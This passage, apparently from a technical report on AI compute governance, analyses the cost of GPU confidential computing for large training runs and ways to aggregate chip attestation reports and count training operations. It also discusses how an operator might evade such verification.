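Pre-training on text needs very little data from the CPU. The earlier trillion-weight example used about 17 trillion tokens in 60 days, or 3.3 million tokens per second. At four bytes per token, the whole cluster would need 13 megabytes per second, far less than the 11 gigabytes per second that a single GPU can receive in confidential mode. Images require more data, and in Lee and colleagues' two-GPU tests, encrypting and authenticating them on the CPU took 6% to 9% of the training time.

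Checkpoints are much larger but less frequent. They contain the weights and the state of the *optimiser*, the part of the training program that calculates how far to move each weight. If the two together take 14 bytes per weight, a trillion-weight model has a 14-terabyte checkpoint, or about 109 gigabytes for each of the 128 GPUs that hold one copy of the model. Moving that to the CPU takes about 9 seconds in confidential mode and 2 seconds outside it. With a checkpoint every half hour, the extra 7 seconds is about 0.4% of the training time. The operator could reduce this by having each copy of the model save a different part of the checkpoint.

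Loading a checkpoint after a failure could add more delay if the software is not adapted to confidential mode. Yin and Wang loaded a finished model of about 63 gigabytes into a confidential B300. The standard loading program took 287 seconds, and a version that set up several parallel connections in advance took 8.4 seconds. With 20,000 GPUs that each ran for an average of 50,000 hours before failing, the example cluster would restart about 576 times in 60 days. If its loading times were similar, the slower program would add almost two days to the run.

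Some training programs also keep the optimiser state in the CPU's memory to save space on the GPU. At every step, each GPU must then send its gradients to the CPU and get the updated weights back. For the trillion-weight model, that is about 16 gigabytes in each direction. Together, the two transfers would take about 2.7 seconds in confidential mode and 0.6 seconds without it, so an operator using confidential mode has a good reason to keep the optimiser state on the GPU.

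The matrix multiplications, the activations and the weights normally stay on the GPU, so they avoid this path, as does NVLink traffic.

### Why inference figures do not carry over

NVIDIA advertises that confidential mode delivers up to 98% of normal performance. That figure is for inference (running a finished model), and the company has not published an equivalent for training. In its tests of a 397-billion-weight model on B300s, throughput fell by 1.0% to 7.5%, depending on the number of simultaneous requests and the length of the text.

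Other inference results vary widely. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports losses of 17.7% and 21.1% for two smaller models on a single H100. Khan and colleagues measured losses of 34% to 39% on a single B200 with standard software. With modified software and a different model, the loss was usually under 1%.

Much of that improvement came from solving a problem specific to inference. A model generates text one token at a time, and the GPU sends each new token back to the CPU. In confidential mode, the CPU program stops to wait for this small copy, which delays the next token. In the modified software, a separate worker waits for the copy so that the main program can continue. Training processes many tokens together and does not have to return each one to the CPU before continuing, so the same change would probably help it much less.

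### Beyond eight GPUs

No published test of confidential training has used more than eight GPUs, and a frontier run can use more than ten thousand times as many. The network is the biggest thing missing from these tests. If a step took 14 seconds, as in the dense-model test, and the slower route through the CPU added 1.7 seconds to the exchange of gradients, the step would take another 12% longer unless the GPUs could compute during the exchange.

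The results also cannot be extrapolated to racks of 72 GPUs. Kernel launch overhead roughly doubled from one GPU to eight, and nobody has published a figure for 72. All the training tests used Intel CPUs, while Grace Blackwell racks use NVIDIA's own.

Rare delays also matter more in a large cluster, because every step waits for the slowest GPU. Suppose confidential mode caused each GPU to stall at random, once in 10,000 steps on average. On a server with eight GPUs, a stall would occur about once in 1,250 steps, so a 100-step test would probably miss it. In a cluster of 20,000 GPUs, at least one GPU would stall in about 86% of steps.

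The published tests also leave out startup time. Khan and colleagues did not measure how long it takes to start a confidential VM or complete attestation. The omission makes no difference for a test that lasts a few minutes, but during a run of several weeks, the delay would recur with each replacement machine.

### The cost for a 20,000-accelerator run

A 5% loss in training speed would lengthen the 60-day example run by about three days (60 ÷ 0.95 = 63.2 days). To finish on time, the operator would need about 1,050 more accelerators, assuming the larger cluster was just as efficient.

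At a 10% loss in training speed, the lowest measured in the training tests, the operator would need almost seven more days or 2,200 more accelerators. At 21%, the loss measured for full fine-tuning on B300s, it would need 16 more days or 5,300 more accelerators.

The slowdown also makes a verifier's upper limit, the number of operations the chips could have performed at peak speed during the run, less useful. The run still needs 1.04 × 10²⁶ operations but takes longer, so at a loss of 21% the limit rises from 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations to 3.3 × 10²⁶. Adding accelerators instead of running longer would raise the limit by the same amount.

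Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that developers would accept extra costs of 1% to 2% in typical circumstances, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% with high-level support. A run that loses 10% of its throughput needs 11% more accelerator time, and one that loses 21% needs 27% more. By that guess, even the best training result adds more cost than developers would accept under ordinary regulation, and full fine-tuning on B300s adds more than they would accept even with high-level support.

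TDISP should reduce part of the slowdown by removing the bounce buffers. Khan and colleagues expect the slowdown from encrypting NVLink to remain, because it comes from the hardware and no software change can remove it.

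## Combining thousands of reports into one statement

If a verifier attests each of the 20,000 accelerators in the example run every hour for 60 days, it receives 20,000 × 24 × 60 = 28.8 million reports. A regulator needs one statement about the run, and a way to test that statement without reading every report behind it. The procedure could go as follows:

1. The verifier and the operator fix the membership list, which gives the identifier of every GPU, switch and CPU in the run.
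2. At the start of each hour, the verifier sends out fresh nonces.
3. Software in each server collects a report from every chip, with the nonce inside.
4. A program for each server or rack checks the reports against the list, the certificates and the reference values.
5. That program signs a summary and passes it up to a program for the whole cluster, which combines the summaries.
6. The cluster program publishes a *commitment*, a short fingerprint of all the evidence. The operator cannot change the evidence afterwards without breaking the match.

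Parts of this exist as products, but no company or research group appears to have published a system that does all of it for a training cluster.

### Roles and levels

The usual terms for such systems come from *RFC 9334*, a description of remote attestation by the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards. In its terms, a GPU is an *attester*, which produces evidence. An *endorser* vouches for the attester's signing key, and a *reference value provider* supplies the expected measurements. The verifier judges the evidence, and a *relying party*, such as a regulator, acts on the verdict. One organisation can hold several roles. NVIDIA is the endorser and reference value provider for its GPUs, and also the verifier when a customer uses its online service.

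The RFC calls a machine that contains several attesters a *composite device*. One example is a large router with many slots. Each slot can produce evidence about itself, but only the main slot can communicate with the verifier. The main slot, called the *lead attester*, collects the other slots' evidence, adds evidence about the layout of the whole router, and sends it all to the verifier. Several routers can form a larger composite device in the same way, with one router as the lead attester.

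A training cluster could follow this pattern with more levels. The confidential VM would be the lead attester for its server, one server for its rack, and one machine for the cluster. The RFC is informational and defines no formats for this. According to a later IETF draft on composite attesters, the original definition left unclear who signs and who judges the evidence at each level.

A lead attester can also check the other attesters' evidence itself and pass on only the results. This saves the outside verifier a lot of work, but the verdict depends on a checking program that runs on the operator's machines. The evidence would have to include that program's measurements, and the outside verifier would need access to the original reports so it could repeat some of the checks.

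The membership list matters because a valid report shows only that a GPU is genuine. The RFC compares this to a company network that should admit only the laptops the company owns, not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer. Without a list, an operator could replace a missing report with one from any spare GPU.

### One fingerprint for 20,000 reports

A *Merkle tree*, or tree of hashes, can produce the commitment. The program hashes each of the 20,000 reports, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. The first round of pairing leaves 10,000 hashes, and the third leaves 2,500, one for each eight-GPU server. After 15 rounds, a single 32-byte hash remains, called the *root*. Changing one bit of any report would change the root.

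To prove that a particular GPU's report is in the tree, the operator provides the report and the 15 hashes needed to compute the root from it. The verifier hashes the report, joins the result to the first of the 15 hashes and hashes the pair, then repeats this with each remaining hash in order. If the last result equals the published root, the report is in the tree. The proof takes 15 × 32 = 480 bytes. A single tree over all 28.8 million reports would need 25 hashes, or 800 bytes.

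The CPU can sign its server's part of the tree because its report includes a field that the VM's software fills in. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), this field holds 64 bytes on AMD processors, exactly enough for a 32-byte hash of the server's GPU reports and a 32-byte nonce.

Each hour's root can also cover the previous hour's root, which links the whole run into one chain. A 60-day run would produce 1,440 roots, totaling 46 kilobytes. If the verifier receives each root within the hour, the operator cannot rewrite the record of week two in week six.

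The tree also lets a verifier work from a sample. The operator publishes the root first, and the verifier then picks GPUs at random and asks for their reports and proofs. As calculated earlier, an operator would have to hide the work of 710 of the 20,000 accelerators to bring the example run below 10²⁶ operations. If those 710 reports were invalid or missing, a sample of 100 would catch at least one with a probability of

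1 − (1 − 710/20,000)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 97%.

Checking the sample would not catch a false report with a valid signature, because it can be included in the tree just like a true one. It also cannot reveal GPUs that the operator left off the membership list.

### Storage and checking

NVIDIA's software reserves 8,192 bytes for each GPU report, according to the documentation page *cuda.bindings.nvml.ConfComputeGpuAttestationReport*. The exact length of a report is hard to find, but at that maximum, 28.8 million reports would take 236 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary drive. Each GPU's certificates take up to 5,120 more bytes, according to NVIDIA's *cuda.bindings.nvml.ConfComputeGpuCertificate*. The verifier can store them once per GPU and again only when they change, which adds about 100 megabytes. An AMD CPU's report is about one kilobyte, so hourly reports from 2,500 servers would add 3.6 gigabytes.

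The checking load depends on how long each attestation takes. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports an average of 1.16 seconds, from collecting the evidence to the verdict, over 100 attestations of a confidential VM with one H200. The table uses that average to estimate the load for different intervals between checks.

| Interval | GPU reports in 60 days | Maximum storage | Checks under way at once, on average |
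|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 1.2 million | 10 gigabytes | 0.3 |
| 1 hour | 28.8 million | 236 gigabytes | 6 |
| 5 minutes | 346 million | 2.8 terabytes | 77 |

NVIDIA's *Configuration* lists the longest interval in the table as the default in NVIDIA's own fleet monitoring service, and the shortest as the minimum. An organisation that inspects a cluster of this size could easily handle even the load from five-minute intervals.

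Real checks would take longer than the 1.16 seconds measured in the *EnclaveX* test, where the verifier ran on the same host as the VM, already had Intel's certificates, and could check only some of the H200's measurements. But most of the extra time would be spent waiting for the network, and a verifier can wait for many reports at once. The test ran attestation alone, so it didn't measure how much signing a report would slow down a GPU during training.

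Existing services would require many separate requests. Intel accepts at most eight GPUs per request, so a rack of 72 GPUs would need nine requests, and the example cluster would send 2,500 an hour. The results don't link one request to another, so the cluster needs its own layer to combine them.

### Covering weeks with reports that describe moments

The RFC describes three ways to show that evidence is fresh. A device can add a signed timestamp, but many protected environments have no clock of their own and would have to rely on the operator's. The verifier can send nonces, but it must then create and store 20,000 of them every hour. Or a distributor can send everyone the same changing value, called an *epoch ID*, so the verifier needs to store only the latest few.

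A cluster could combine the last two methods. The verifier would send out one unpredictable value each hour, and each GPU's nonce would be the hash of that value and the GPU's identifier. An NVIDIA nonce is 32 bytes long, the same length as a common type of hash. The verifier could calculate all 20,000 nonces itself when it needed them, and no two GPUs would share one. To allow for delays, the verifier could accept the previous hour's value for a few minutes after sending a new one.

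The IETF notes that a nonce shows when the attester signed the claims in a report, but not when it created them. An operator that knows when the next check is due could also exploit the time before it. The GPU's session keys help because they still work at the next check only if the GPU has not been reset in between. Checking at random times would make the gaps harder to exploit.

Session keys give the strongest evidence when a machine can obtain them only in an attested state. Khan, Asad and Grunseid say the GPU releases its session keys only after the certificates and reports are verified. But the operator may be the one who acts on the result, since NVIDIA leaves it to the user or the control software to mark the GPU as ready for work.

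An inspector would do better to tie the verdict to the keys that encrypt gradients between servers. For example, if a server needed a verdict less than two hours old to renew those keys, it could no longer take part in the run after failing a check or skipping two in a row. This would fit the RFC's *passport model*, in which the attester keeps a signed verdict and shows it to others. The other servers could then check the verdict without contacting the verifier.

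Something similar exists for *federated learning*, where several organisations train a model together without sharing their data. NVFlare's *Confidential Computing* describes software that lets participants collect each other's attestation results and check them against a security policy. The software supports NVIDIA GPUs and Intel and AMD CPUs. Federated learning usually involves far fewer participants than a frontier cluster has servers, and each participant has its own reasons to distrust the others, whereas a single operator controls every server in a frontier cluster.

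#### Firmware updates

A firmware update resets the GPU and wipes its session keys. Gu and colleagues found that it also changes the attestation key, which depends partly on the firmware. The device identity key stays the same and signs a certificate for the new attestation key. The membership list should therefore identify each GPU by its device identity key, because if it used attestation keys, the whole cluster would look like a new set of chips after every update.

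An update during a run also temporarily leaves the cluster with two firmware versions. The verifier would have to accept both until a deadline and then reject the old one. In Petrie and Aarne's design, a guarantee processor would accept an update only if enough of the agreed stakeholders had approved it, so neither the operator nor the manufacturer could change the rules alone. They also note that some devices have *rollback protection*, which makes them refuse firmware older than a stored version number. This would prevent an operator from passing a check and then returning to a version with a known flaw.

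CPUs can also need fixes during a run. The newest version of AMD's attestation report separately lists the security mitigations that were active when the VM started and those active when the CPU signs the report. A verifier could use the second list to check the machine's current protection.

#### Failed GPUs and their replacements

At the failure rate assumed earlier, about 576 GPUs would fail during the 60-day run, or nearly ten a day. If the operator swapped the whole server each time, up to 4,608 new GPUs would be added, and the membership list would grow from 20,000 entries to up to 24,608. A tree with 15 levels has room for 32,768, so each proof would still need only 15 hashes.

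The list should record when servers join and leave, as well as the last valid report from each server that leaves. Each hour's commitment should also cover the current version of the list, so that the operator cannot later add a server to that version or remove one from it.

A GPU that fails at 10:20 leaves 20 minutes without a closing report. To be safe, a verifier checking an upper limit could count every GPU in the failed server as active for the full hour. Over the whole run, this would add at most 4,608 GPU-hours, or 0.016%, to a total of 28.8 million. Hourly reports are therefore frequent enough to handle ordinary failures.

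### Who does the checking

NVIDIA's online service is the easiest choice, and NVIDIA recommends it in *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)*. At cluster scale, however, the record of the run would depend on that service. Under Intel's arrangement, Intel issues no verdict if NVIDIA's service is unavailable, and the nonce may expire after a long delay. NVIDIA announced that it would limit the rate of requests from users without an access key, starting in August 2025. Its free service for research and development has no guaranteed level of service (NVIDIA, 2025).

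The attestation tool can save evidence to a file for later checking, according to NVIDIA's *Command Reference*. Checking can therefore wait until after an outage, provided the reports contain the right nonces and their root reached the verifier on time. The verifier should also save the reference values and revocation answers that applied when the evidence was collected. Otherwise, evidence that was valid during the run might fail a check in 2028, because the certificates behind NVIDIA's reference values expire in late 2027 in Intel's sample result.

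The online service also raises a privacy problem, because NVIDIA would see hour by hour which GPUs were running and with which firmware. The IETF warns that evidence can contain sensitive information and that an attester has to trust whoever receives it. A Chinese developer would have good reason not to send such a record to an American company.

A local verifier performs the same checks on the inspector's own computers. NVIDIA's open-source attestation software can read reference values from local files (NVIDIA, *Attestation SDK C++*). Intel's service can also use a local verifier, but it still fetches reference values and revocation status from NVIDIA. Software from the company Confident Security collects evidence from GPUs and NVSwitch chips but sends it to NVIDIA's service for checking (Sam, *Open-Sourcing go-nvtrust*). Local verification can hide the run from NVIDIA, but NVIDIA still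 decides which chips and firmware count as genuine.

**Key tables** would reduce that power. The RFC allows a verifier to hold the public keys of particular devices instead of accepting every key the manufacturer certifies. If several governments each held a copy of the table, as Petrie and Aarne propose for their own devices, NVIDIA could not create an identity for a fake GPU without the governments noticing that its key was missing from their copies. At 100 bytes per key, a table for 20,000 GPUs would take only two megabytes. Filling it would be hard because the parties would have to observe manufacturing or collect keys from the chips in person. The table also would not help them find out what closed-source firmware does.

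Several verifiers can also check the same evidence, which protects against a dishonest or careless verifier. But if they all depend on the same manufacturer's certificates, anyone with that manufacturer's leaked key could mislead all of them at once. *Remote Attestation with Multiple Verifiers*, an IETF draft (Deshpande, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), describes ways for verifiers to divide up a complex system and coordinate their verdicts.

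### When some signatures are wrong

Researchers with physical access have broken commercial confidential-computing hardware, so a verifier has to plan for false statements with valid signatures. The damage depends on how many chips are affected and where they are in the hierarchy.

One GPU performs 0.005% of the example run's operations, so a false figure from one GPU hardly matters. A false summary could hide the work of 72 GPUs if it covers a rack, or of every GPU if it covers the cluster. This is a strong reason to keep the original reports used in every summary, so that a verifier can recalculate any part of the total.

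A verifier can also work out how many bad signers a claim can survive. Suppose the operator stops the example run after 52 days, at about 9 × 10²⁵ operations, and the verifier no longer trusts k of the chips. It can ignore their figures and assume that each one ran at its peak of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second throughout. With L as the length of the run in seconds, the total is at most

T_max = (20,000 − k) · 10¹⁵ · L + k · 2.5 × 10¹⁵ · L

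This stays below 10²⁶ if k is at most about 1,500. The claim that the run stayed under the threshold would therefore still hold even if 7.5% of the chips reported false figures, provided that the membership list is complete and the other figures are correct. If the same run lasted 60 days, it would exceed the threshold even with no bad signers.

If one flaw affects every chip of the same model, k is 20,000, and the verifier has only an upper limit of 2.2 × 10²⁶ operations for the 52 days.

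The membership list makes a stolen key less useful. An attacker who steals one GPU's key can sign only as that GPU, and the verifier would notice if the same identity appeared in two racks. If the verifier checked only that each key belonged to some genuine GPU, the attacker could use one stolen key to sign for any number of machines. The same is true of CPU keys, so the list should include the CPUs.

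This is why some designers aim for *tamper evidence*, meaning that an attack leaves traces an inspector can find. Petrie and Aarne think past work can be verified as long as nobody could tamper with a large number of devices undetected. Ansari recommends the same standard and compares it to nuclear inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. An operator would have to open hundreds of enclosures to hide 710 chips, and an inspector who examined 100 at random would probably find one that had been opened. Today's GPUs don't have tamper-evident enclosures.

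#### Revocation

When NVIDIA learns that someone has stolen a key, it can revoke the key's certificate. Each GPU's verification result shows whether its certificates are good, revoked or of unknown status, and includes a field for the reason. The revocation service's response contains its own nonce, so an operator cannot replay a response from before the theft.

If the revocation comes in week six, the verifier also has to decide what to do with the first five weeks of reports. A thief who obtained a key in week four could not insert false reports into the trees for weeks one to three, because the verifier already had the chain of hourly roots for those weeks. The verifier could keep those reports and treat the GPU as untrusted from week four. If nobody knew when the theft happened, the verifier would have to distrust the GPU for the whole run.

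The remedy depends on which secret has leaked. New firmware gives a GPU a new attestation key, so an update could make a stolen attestation key useless once verifiers rejected the old firmware. An attacker with the fused secret could calculate the new key as well, and the only remedy would be to remove the GPU from the run.

#### Failures with innocent causes

Some genuine GPUs fail attestation. NVIDIA describes a repair for Hopper GPUs that permanently disables a faulty memory channel by changing fuses on the chip. The GPU still works normally, but its measurements change, and older drivers that don't account for the repair can report a mismatch. Missing reference values, unsupported driver and firmware combinations, and expired certificates can also cause failures, according to NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide*.

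Even rare errors occur often at cluster scale. If one report in 100,000 failed for an innocent reason, the example run would produce about 288 such failures, with at least one in 18% of the hours. NVIDIA's format for several GPUs includes an overall result that is either true or false. If a cluster used the same format and one failed report made the overall result false, the result would be false in those hours even though nothing was wrong.

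A useful statement would instead give numbers, such as 19,996 GPUs passed, three failed and one sent no report, with a reason for each exception. The current format can support this at server level, because NVIDIA also returns a separate result for each GPU and switch. The verifier and operator would have to agree in advance how many exceptions to allow and how quickly the operator must explain them. That limit should be well below the 710 GPUs that would change the answer in the example. The verifier should also look for patterns, since the same 50 GPUs failing every night is more suspicious than 50 scattered failures.

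### The closest existing systems

NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence checks GPUs across a fleet. The company made it generally available in May 2026 (Converge Digest, 2026) and offers it free to owners and tenants of its data-centre GPUs. According to NVIDIA, a program on each server collects signed evidence from the GPUs and sends it to NVIDIA's online service, every day or on demand. The operator can see the results on a dashboard and download a report on the fleet's current state.

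This service covers the collecting and checking steps, but NVIDIA designed it for operators who want to look after their own machines. The operator chooses which servers to enrol. The inventory report is a CSV file, a plain table that anyone can edit, and NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* mentions no signature on it. A regulator might be able to get a more reliable copy from NVIDIA, which keeps the data for 365 days by default.

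The service's attestation also does not work on the protected clusters described so far. It requires Blackwell or newer GPUs in machines that are *not* in confidential mode, according to NVIDIA's *RPM Installation*. An operator that used GPU confidential computing for its training run would need another system to combine the reports.

*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) assumes much less trust, describing a network in which independent owners supply the GPU servers. Each server's VM attests all its GPUs as it boots, then places their evidence inside the CPU's signed report. The network repeats the checks while the server runs and spreads them over several validators so that no single one can manipulate the result. The network verifies that each server is sound, but does not combine the results into a statement about a joint training run.

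NVIDIA is working on attesting larger groups of GPUs. In a June 2026 talk, Nertney and Gilson (2026) covered attestation for whole Vera Rubin racks and a "multi-node solution" for confidential computing. One problem they listed is how to bind separate components together so that an attacker cannot pass on another machine's report or substitute a different chip, and this problem already arises within a single server.

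## Counting the operations that went into the model

A verifier could hold 28.8 million valid reports on the example run and still not know how many operations the chips performed. To count the operations that contributed to the model, it needs a meter on each chip and a way to tell which metered operations to include. Petrie and Aarne have designed a method for tracing operations to a model, but it assumes that every chip already has a reliable meter.

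### Meters on the chip

The simplest meter counts clock cycles. Multiplying the count by the most operations a chip can perform per cycle gives an upper limit on the operations performed, which depends heavily on the number format. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) gives the peak speed of the A100, an NVIDIA GPU from 2020, as 312 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers. The peak is twice as high with 8-bit integers, but only 19.5 trillion with 32-bit numbers on the chip's ordinary processing units. At 1,410 megahertz, the highest clock speed recorded in the paper, the chip can perform about 221,000 16-bit operations per cycle or 14,000 32-bit ones. Cycles also pass while a chip waits for data, so a stalled chip and a busy one can have the same count.

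Performance counters come closer to measuring work. *Penrose* (Davies, 2025) lists A100 counters that record the cycles in which a particular unit, such as the one that multiplies matrices, was active. A verifier that knows the number format can multiply these cycles by the unit's operations per cycle to estimate how many operations it performed. The estimate may be too high if the matrices were too small to fill the unit.

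Reading the counters can greatly slow a program. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's profiling tool Nsight Compute adds 1,200% to 5,300% to a program's running time. At that rate, the 60-day example run would take more than two years. Part of the slowdown comes from the tool itself, which NVIDIA built for debugging and not for continuous use. Davies, who works at NVIDIA, designed Penrose to collect counter data at normal speed on existing hardware.

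This meter can't be used in confidential mode for now because that mode turns the counters off. Asad and Grunseid found that on the B200, NVIDIA's profiler still starts but turns off its own GPU tracing. A GPU in the development mode fails attestation, so a verifier cannot get both counter readings and a passing attestation from the same confidential GPU.

Software can also count operations by scanning the programs sent to the GPU. Multiplying an m × k matrix by a k × n matrix takes about 2·m·k·n operations, half of them multiplications and half additions. For two square matrices with 2,048 rows each, that is about 1.7 × 10¹⁰ operations. Scanning is still possible in confidential mode because the driver inside the confidential VM handles every program before encrypting it. The CPU's report could cover the scanning software.

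Scanning works only if the software can tell what each program will do. Petrie and Aarne note that no method can do this for every program, although they are unsure how much that matters for AI training. In a mixture-of-experts model, the data determines which weights process each token, so the software would have to record operations as they happen. One of Petrie and Aarne's suggestions is to allow only a library of known operations.

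A second processor would repeat random samples of the calculations. To keep up with one of the 192 processing blocks in a Blackwell GPU, it would need about 1/192 of the GPU's computing power. If the samples match, the GPU did the declared work, but it may also have done other work.

The last option is to estimate the number of operations from power use. GPUs already measure their own power, and Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode either didn't change energy use or slightly lowered it. Estimating this way is difficult because different operations use very different amounts of energy.

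| Meter | What it measures | Main sources of error | In confidential mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock cycles | Time the chip was running | Stalled cycles, number format | A general timer works, but precise event timing does not |
| Performance counters | Cycles in which a unit was active | Number format, partly filled units | Off |
| Scanned programs | Operations the programs call for | Unrecognised programs, work that depends on the data | Possible inside the confidential VM |
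| Power | Energy used | Energy per operation | Still measurable |

Current GPUs do not sign any of these measurements. Rahman and Tajdari use nine readings from NVIDIA's management software (GPU and memory utilisation, memory used, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and PCIe traffic in each direction) to distinguish training from other work, not to count operations. Their method also needs a way to stop an operator who owns the hardware from changing the readings. Kimpson and colleagues write that the necessary tamper-resistant connections and attested monitoring firmware do not yet exist. O'Gara and colleagues list secure meters and *monotonic counters*, which can only count upwards, among the components that need research.

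As a stopgap, attested software in the confidential VM could take the readings over its encrypted connection to the GPU and put a hash of them in the CPU's report. The verifier would have to trust NVIDIA's firmware to supply correct values, but it already trusts that firmware for attestation. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) tested timing and memory measurements for cases where a verifier trusts neither the GPU nor the computer around it. These measurements reveal patterns of activity but do not count operations.

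### Estimating operations from power

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) estimates the number of operations by multiplying a chip's power draw by its energy efficiency over the period in question. Efficiency is hard to determine because it varies with temperature, cooling, wear and workload. According to *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026), models that link power to activity need calibration data and often do not carry over to other chip generations.

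Kimpson and colleagues measured how the energy used per operation on an A100 varies with the type of operation and the values involved. Multiplying 8-bit zeros took the least energy, 0.786 picojoules per operation (a picojoule is a trillionth of a joule). Operations on 32-bit numbers chosen to make the circuits switch as much as possible took the most, 19.5 picojoules. Even among 16-bit operations, the energy ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, depending mostly on the values being multiplied, so one kilowatt-hour could power between 1.6 × 10¹⁸ and 3.3 × 10¹⁸ of them.

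The GPU's idle power also varied, from 63 watts when cold to 96 watts just after heavy work. The only accuracy figure found for NVIDIA's built-in power readings, plus or minus 5%, applies to much older GPUs. With a meter outside the chip, the operator would no longer control the reading, but the energy per operation would be just as uncertain.

Ordinary training programs vary less than these extremes. In 2026 a researcher ran 88 versions of a language-model training program on two V100s, data-centre GPUs from 2017, joined by NVLink, while software recorded the GPUs' power, memory activity and NVLink traffic. The researcher fitted an estimator to two-thirds of the versions, tested it on the rest, and repeated this with 200 random splits.

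The median error was 15.1% with all three signals and 12.9% with power alone. A small neural network reduced it to 10.4%. The researcher had previously got below 10% on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small single-board computer.

The researcher then tried to fool the estimators without changing the readings. The most successful strategy raised the median error to about 25%, and one configuration hid 41% of the operations. The neural network was the most accurate on ordinary programs but also the easiest to fool. Capping the GPUs' power had little effect on the error. Inserting three six-second pauses made the monitoring software report one run as four. These tests used only 16-bit numbers and randomly generated text, and the same person designed both the attacks and the defence.

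Even the 10.4% error is too large for the example run, which exceeds the American thresholds by less than 4%. Averaging over 20,000 GPUs would not remove the error, because they all run the same program and their estimates would tend to be wrong in the same direction. If the operator could hide 41% of the operations, the estimate would be 6.1 × 10²⁵, well below the thresholds.

### Why the chips' totals cannot simply be added

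If every GPU had a perfect, signed meter, adding the readings would give the number of operations the whole cluster performed. That total is useful for checking against an inventory of chips, but it may be very different from the number of operations that went into one model, because the same GPUs may also serve users, run tests and train other models.

Petrie and Aarne describe a developer that reports 80% of its computing as inference and 20% as training when the entire data centre is working on one large training run. In the example cluster, this would reduce the declared total from 1.04 × 10²⁶ operations to 2.1 × 10²⁵. A developer could also present consecutive stages of one run as unrelated projects, and in both cases every meter reading would be correct.

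One alternative is to attach a running total to the data, so that each result carries the number of operations used to produce it. But a single total can count operations twice when chips pass results back and forth. In Petrie and Aarne's example, chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends its result to chip B. Chip B performs another 1,000 and returns its own result with a total of 3,000. If chip A adds this to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, although the two chips performed only 3,000 operations.

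The error would grow very quickly in training, where chips exchange gradients at every step. Suppose that at each step, two GPUs each perform one unit of work, then exchange their running totals and add them. After ten steps they have performed 20 units of work between them, but each has a total of 2,046.

### A log that travels with the data

Petrie and Aarne avoid double counting by keeping a separate count for each chip. They call the component that does this an *Interlock*. It is part of their proposed guarantee-processor design and sits on the only path for data entering or leaving the accelerator. Each Interlock keeps a FLOP log, a list of sources with the number of operations from each. The method has four steps:

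1. The operator turns each accelerator off and on again, leaving it off long enough for its memory to clear. This removes any results from earlier work.
2. The Interlock creates a new identifier for this session and sets the session's count to zero. From then on, it adds the accelerator's operations as they happen.
3. When the accelerator sends data to another one, the Interlock puts its entire log in front of the data.
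4. The receiving Interlock reads the log and adds any sources missing from its own. If a source is already there, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

If L(s) is the receiver's count for source s and M(s) is the count in the message, the update is

L(s) ← max(L(s), M(s))

and the total behind the receiver's data is the sum of L(s) over all sources.

Keeping the higher count works because a session's count never falls, so the higher count includes the lower one. In the two-chip example, chip B's reply carries the log "A: 2,000, B: 1,000". Chip A's log already includes its own 2,000, so it adds only B's 1,000 and gets the correct total of 3,000. Computer scientists use a similar structure, called a vector clock, to work out which events in a network could have influenced others.

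An Interlock's log may not include work that other chips have done since their last messages. This is harmless because work whose results have not reached a chip cannot have affected that chip's data.

If the accelerator keeps working during a long transfer, new operations could affect the end of the transfer after the log has already gone out. The Interlock therefore adds a margin to its own count in advance and stops the transfer if the accelerator exceeds that margin. It also holds back incoming data until the transfer is complete.

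The margin does not build up over the run, because receivers keep the highest count instead of adding successive counts. For a 0.6-second transfer, an accelerator in the example would need a margin of 6 × 10¹⁴ operations, roughly a ten-millionth of its work over 60 days.

When data leaves the cluster, the Interlock can sign a certificate containing the full log. If two files' logs share some sources, a verifier can combine the logs without counting those sources twice. Petrie and colleagues describe a similar idea, in which receipts accompany intermediate results and can be traced back to the random numbers that training started from.

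#### A checkpoint and a restart

An example with three chips shows what happens when a machine fails. Chip A performs 400 operations and sends its result to chip B, which performs 300 and saves a checkpoint. The checkpoint's certificate lists 400 operations for A and 300 for B, 700 in total.

Chip A then performs another 200 operations and chip B another 100, but B fails before sending anything. The operator replaces it with chip C, which has performed 500 operations for an unrelated job. The operator turns C off and on again, so C starts a new session with a count of zero, then loads the checkpoint and its log.

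Chip A also goes back to the checkpoint, but without a reset. It repeats its lost 200 operations, which brings its count to 800. Chip C performs 250 operations and then receives A's result.

| Way of counting | Chip A | Chip B | Chip C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of everything the chips did | 800 | 400 | 750 | 1,950 |
| FLOP log in chip C | 800 | 300 | 250 | 1,350 |
| FLOP log if A had also been reset | 600 | 300 | 250 | 1,150 |

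The log leaves out C's unrelated job and B's lost work because neither could have affected the final result. It includes A's lost work because A was never cleared, so something from those operations could have remained in its memory. If the operator had reset A as well, A's count would have been 400 operations from its old session plus 200 from the new one, and the total would have matched the number of operations that went into the model.

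The certificate must also contain a hash of the checkpoint file. Otherwise the operator could take the certificate from an early checkpoint and attach it to a later one, leaving weeks of training out of the count.

### The size of the log

Petrie and Aarne allow 16 bytes for each session's identifier and 12 bytes for its count, enough for numbers up to about 8 × 10²⁸. One more bit marks whether the source is an accelerator or outside data. A log with a million sources would take about 30 megabytes, and the example cluster's 20,000 accelerators would need about 0.6 megabytes. Adding all 4,608 possible replacement GPUs would increase this to about 0.7 megabytes.

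Sending the log with the gradients adds little to the traffic between servers. If one copy of a trillion-weight model occupies 128 GPUs, the example cluster has room for 156 copies. With that many copies, each GPU would send its gradients in pieces of about 100 megabytes under the usual averaging method, so putting the log in front of every piece would add about 0.6%.

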